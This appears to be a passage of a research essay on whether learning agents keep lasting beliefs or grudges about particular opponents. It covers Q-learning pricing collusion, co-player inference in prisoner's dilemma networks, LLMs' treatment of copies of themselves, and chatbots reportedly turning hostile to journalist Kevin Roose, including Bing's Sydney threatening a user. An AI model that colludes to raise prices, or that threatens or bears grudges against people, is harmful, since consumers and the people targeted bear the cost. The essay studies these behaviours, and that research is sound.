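
Here s is the situation, a is the price chosen, π is the profit earned, and s′ is the situation that follows. The last term is the highest entry for s′. The learning rate α, usually 0.15, sets how far one experience moves the entry, and δ, usually 0.95, sets how heavily future profit counts.

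Suppose the entry for a high price is 6.00. The program charges that price, its rival undercuts it, and it earns only 0.10. If the best entry in the new situation is 5.00, the updated entry is 0.85 × 6.00 + 0.15 × (0.10 + 0.95 × 5.00), or about 5.83. This slightly lower value remains after the record of the undercutting is gone, so an experimenter would have to reset the table to erase the effect.

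In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn, 2022), training in this way took more than two million rounds on average before the programs settled. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, pairs of patient language-model sellers, which had fixed weights and a log to read, reached stable high prices after about 195 rounds.

### What happens when the rival changes

Pairs of Q-learning programs usually end up charging well above the competitive price. Three studies then paired each program with one that had trained separately. The table shows the results on a scale where 0 percent is the competitive level and 100 percent is the monopoly level. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) measured prices, and the other two studies measured profits.

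| Study | With the training rival | With a new rival | Learning after the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calvano and colleagues | 85% | About 20% at first | Continues |
| Eschenbaum and colleagues | 70 to 87% | About 0% | Off |
| Lopes de Moraes and De Losso | 67% | 13% | Off |

Calvano and colleagues describe the coordination as "almost completely pair-specific". When their programs kept learning, profits mostly recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time. Eschenbaum and colleagues found that when learning was turned off, high prices did not return, however long the new pair played.

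A trained program's table is thus fitted to one rival, so the program seems to hold a lasting belief about that rival. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested this idea on 1,024 trained pairs. When they forced one program to cut its price for one period, the other lowered its price in 1,013 pairs, and in 98 percent of pairs both then returned to their earlier prices. Calvano and colleagues had interpreted this pattern as punishment followed by forgiveness.

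But when Lopes de Moraes and De Losso forced one program to make a friendly move by raising its price, the other also lowered its own in 960 pairs. This result alone doesn't rule out a punishment strategy, because a rule might punish any departure from the usual price. So they had each program play against a grim-trigger seller, which keeps its price high until the other undercuts it. Of 2,048 programs, 1,577 undercut this seller within four periods and never went back to cooperating. Programs with a working estimate of their opponent should have kept cooperating, because it was so profitable.

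Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that the high prices are a convention between two programs that learned together. In nine out of ten pairs, the two tables together lead back to the same prices from every possible starting point, whatever caused the disturbance. The programs could have learned to punish, because a hand-written punishment rule fits in the same table.

Calvano and colleagues were right that a one-period price cut doesn't pay, since it lost money in 92 percent of the new pairs. But a program that planned its best series of moves against its partner's fixed table would have earned 17.5 percent more on average. The pairs kept their high prices because neither program tried such a series.

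The table also doesn't record who the opponent is. A Q-learning program responds only to the last two prices, so it treats B the same as any other seller who charges the same price. B's behaviour can affect the program's choices for millions of rounds, but the program can't limit those effects to its dealings with B. It is uncertain how much this matters in real markets, since *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) finds little evidence that sellers widely use Q-learning.

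### Training a skill for reading opponents

Training against many different opponents has another effect. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks to play the prisoner's dilemma for 100 rounds per match. Each network played half of its matches against another learning network and half against a fixed program. The program had five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round.

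The network was not told which opponent it faced, so to score well it had to work this out from the moves and adjust. Networks trained only against the fixed programs learned to do this, and found the best reply to a new opponent within a single match.

When Weis and colleagues trained on the full mixture, the networks learned to cooperate with each other. To trace how this happened, they first took a network that had learned to adapt and froze its weights. They then trained a new network against it, which learned to exploit this adaptation by steering the frozen network into cooperating while taking an unfair share of the points for itself. Finally, they trained two such exploiters against each other, and each pushed the other towards cooperation. With one of the two training methods, some of these pairs later fell back into mutual defection.

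Networks ended up defecting instead of cooperating if they trained only with other learners, or if they received a description of their opponent at the start of each match. With the description, a network no longer had to infer what kind of opponent it faced. It could store in its weights a fixed response to the label "another learner", and it learned to defect.

In the main experiment, the weights stored a general method for judging opponents, but no judgement of any particular one. If an opponent cheats such a network and returns in a new match, the network has to identify that opponent's strategy again, with the same skill as before.

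Unlike language models, these networks are recurrent and carry a summary of 128 numbers from round to round within a match. Deleting an old round from the log would leave that summary unchanged, and the network would go on retaliating like the two-state machine described earlier. Weis and colleagues did not train any language models, but they expect them to learn cooperation in a similar way because language models also adapt to what is in their context.

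### Whether models favour copies of themselves

A model might still have learned to trust one particular player, itself. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, had four models play a 20-round public goods game in pairs, choosing each round how many of 10 points to put into a shared pot. They told some models that the other player was "another AI agent" and others, falsely, that it was the same model as themselves. The table shows how many more or fewer points per round a model contributed when it thought it was facing itself. The reworded prompts also left out the per-round reminder of the rules and the request for written reasons.

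| Model | Both told to serve the common good | The same, reworded | Both told to be selfish | The same, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.25 | −0.47 | +2.98 | +0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.44 | −0.26 | +3.25 | +0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.10 | +0.35 | +1.96 | −0.47 |
| Qwen3 235B | −2.83 | −0.08 | +2.64 | −0.63 |

If the models had a fixed loyalty to copies of themselves, telling them they were playing a copy should raise contributions under any instructions. Instead, it lowered contributions when the models were instructed to be generous and raised them when they were instructed to be selfish, and most of the effect disappeared with the new prompts. Claude Sonnet 4's output sometimes included complaints about the repeated reminders, counting up to a seventh, so the format of the original experiment probably influenced its play.

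In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel (2026) studied seven models over more than 200,000 decisions, separating the effect of the other player's identity from that of its expected behaviour. They found that when the other player's choices would match its own, a model cooperated as much with a stranger as with a copy of itself. The apparent favouritism towards copies came from expecting the other player to make the same choice.

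Such an expectation can make cooperation look profitable even in a single round. Let q be the probability that the other player makes the same choice as the agent. With the standard payoffs, the agent can expect:

cooperate: 3q + 0 × (1 − q) = 3q

defect: 1q + 5 × (1 − q) = 5 − 4q

Cooperation is the better choice when q is above 5/7, or about 71 percent. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. Some say the agent should treat its own choice as evidence of what the other player will do. Others say it should ignore the connection because its choice does not cause the other player's, in which case defection is always better.

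The models also differ from one another. Kundu and colleagues gave each model a similarity score between 0 and 100 percent. Six of the nine models always defected at 0 and switched to full cooperation between 60 and 80 percent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70 percent of its answers at a score of 80, but in none at 100. Each figure comes from only ten answers. The models' written reasons were mostly about their own payoff and hardly ever about the welfare of both players.

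Models can form these expectations from very little evidence. Gemini and Claude responded to similarity scores that were random noise, and three models cooperated after learning only that a score existed but was unavailable. An agent that seems attached to a familiar partner may likewise be responding to one sentence in the prompt that makes the partner sound predictable.

A copy might also reveal itself through its writing. Researchers disagree about whether models can recognise their own text. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) cites two studies that found better than chance recognition and a third, covering ten models, that mostly found none. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports very high accuracy from a sentence or two, but only in a model that had been through the later stages of training. An agent that can recognise its own text might treat an unnamed copy differently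 from other players even after a full wipe. An experimenter who brings back an old partner should therefore compare it with a new partner that runs on the same model.

### Chatbots and Kevin Roose

A belief about a named person can enter the weights most directly through text about that person. The journalist Kevin Roose thinks this happened to him. In *What happened next when a chatbot told me to leave my wife*, he recalls a two-hour conversation on Valentine's Day 2023 with Sydney, the chatbot inside Microsoft's Bing search engine. His article about it spread widely, and many other outlets covered the story.

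For months afterwards, readers sent Roose screenshots of chatbots that turned hostile when his name came up. In 2024 a user asked a version of Meta's Llama 3 how it felt about him, and it responded with several paragraphs of complaint ending in "I hate Kevin Roose", according to passages of his column that Longreads reproduces. Llama 3 had no connection to Microsoft and came out more than a year after the conversation. Roose thinks these systems had learned to associate his name with the downfall of a well-known chatbot. In The New York Times' *How Do You Change a Chatbot’s Mind?* (2024), the computer scientist Mark Riedl told him that text a model memorises is "memorialized in the language model".

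Training could give a model a lasting hostility toward a particular person. A model that trains on hundreds of articles about Roose and Sydney will learn to predict what usually follows his name. That association would survive any deletion of context, and every copy of the model would have it. But Roose had done nothing to Llama 3, so its hostility would be closer to a bad reputation picked up from the press than to an ordinary grudge. If the model could still recount the story of Sydney, it would also still have a record of the offence.

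Web search is a simpler explanation for chatbots that have it. They can look up the name, find the same articles and respond to them within their context. Bing's chatbot reacted to news about itself within days of its launch, far too soon for retraining to be a likely cause. Willison, in *Notes from Bing Chat*, lists an Ars Technica headline from 14 February 2023 saying that it "loses its mind when fed Ars Technica article". Petillo, introducing an interview about AI safety, recounts that it threatened a user after learning his name and recognising him as someone who had tested its defences. It may have recognised him by searching for his name.

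The angry reply could also have been role-play. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* explains that a model has no default personality after the first stage of training and can continue a text in the voice of a hostile character. Asking a chatbot how it feels about Roose "these days" suggests that the two have a history, and an angry reply would fit that premise. The model might have written a tirade about any journalist if asked the same way.

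Screenshots are also a biased sample, since few people would send Roose a polite answer. They may leave out earlier messages in which the user asked for hostility. Later training can also override what a model learned from the web. A comment on *the void*, an essay about the characters that chatbots play, argues that later training "massively" outweighs the effect of first-stage text about AI. If so, news coverage alone is less likely to give a model a strong grudge, although the right prompt could still bring out the association.

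Nobody seems to have published a controlled test of the Roose case. One would be easy to run on Llama 3, whose weights are public. Researchers could turn off web search, ask the same question hundreds of times about Roose and about equally famous journalists, and count the hostile answers. They could then have the model play the prisoner's dilemma against a player called Kevin Roose and against players with other names, because a model that writes angrily about Roose may not make hostile moves against him. They could also test a model trained before February 2023. If it was just as hostile to Roose, the articles about Sydney could not be the cause.

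### If agents trained on their own matches

If developers regularly trained deployed agents on their own interactions, an opponent's betrayal could alter the weights. Deleting every log and note would then no longer remove its effects, and the developers would have to restore an earlier version of the model or retrain it.

Whether the agent would learn to distrust B in particular depends on the training data. If the matches don't identify the players, the agent can't connect the loss with B. It might instead adapt to its most frequent partner, as the pricing programs did, or become more suspicious of everyone. General suspicion seems quite likely, given that Liu and colleagues changed Mistral 7B's play in four games by training it on reasoning from only one of those games. If the matches name B often enough, the agent could learn to defect when it sees that name, much as the networks that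 received labels learned to defect against other learners.

Many agents share one set of weights, so a grudge formed in this way could spread to agents that had never dealt with B. It could also outlast a change in B's behaviour. When the pricing programs were paired with new rivals, they first repeated what had worked with the old ones and needed thousands more rounds to adjust. An agent that met B only occasionally would be slow to gain the experience it needed to adjust.

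Developers could check whether training stored hostility towards a particular player, B, in the weights by keeping a copy of the model from before the training. Both versions would start with empty contexts and play against B and against strangers, with the opponents appearing under several names. Training would have stored such hostility if only the newer version treated B worse than the strangers, and only when it saw B's name.
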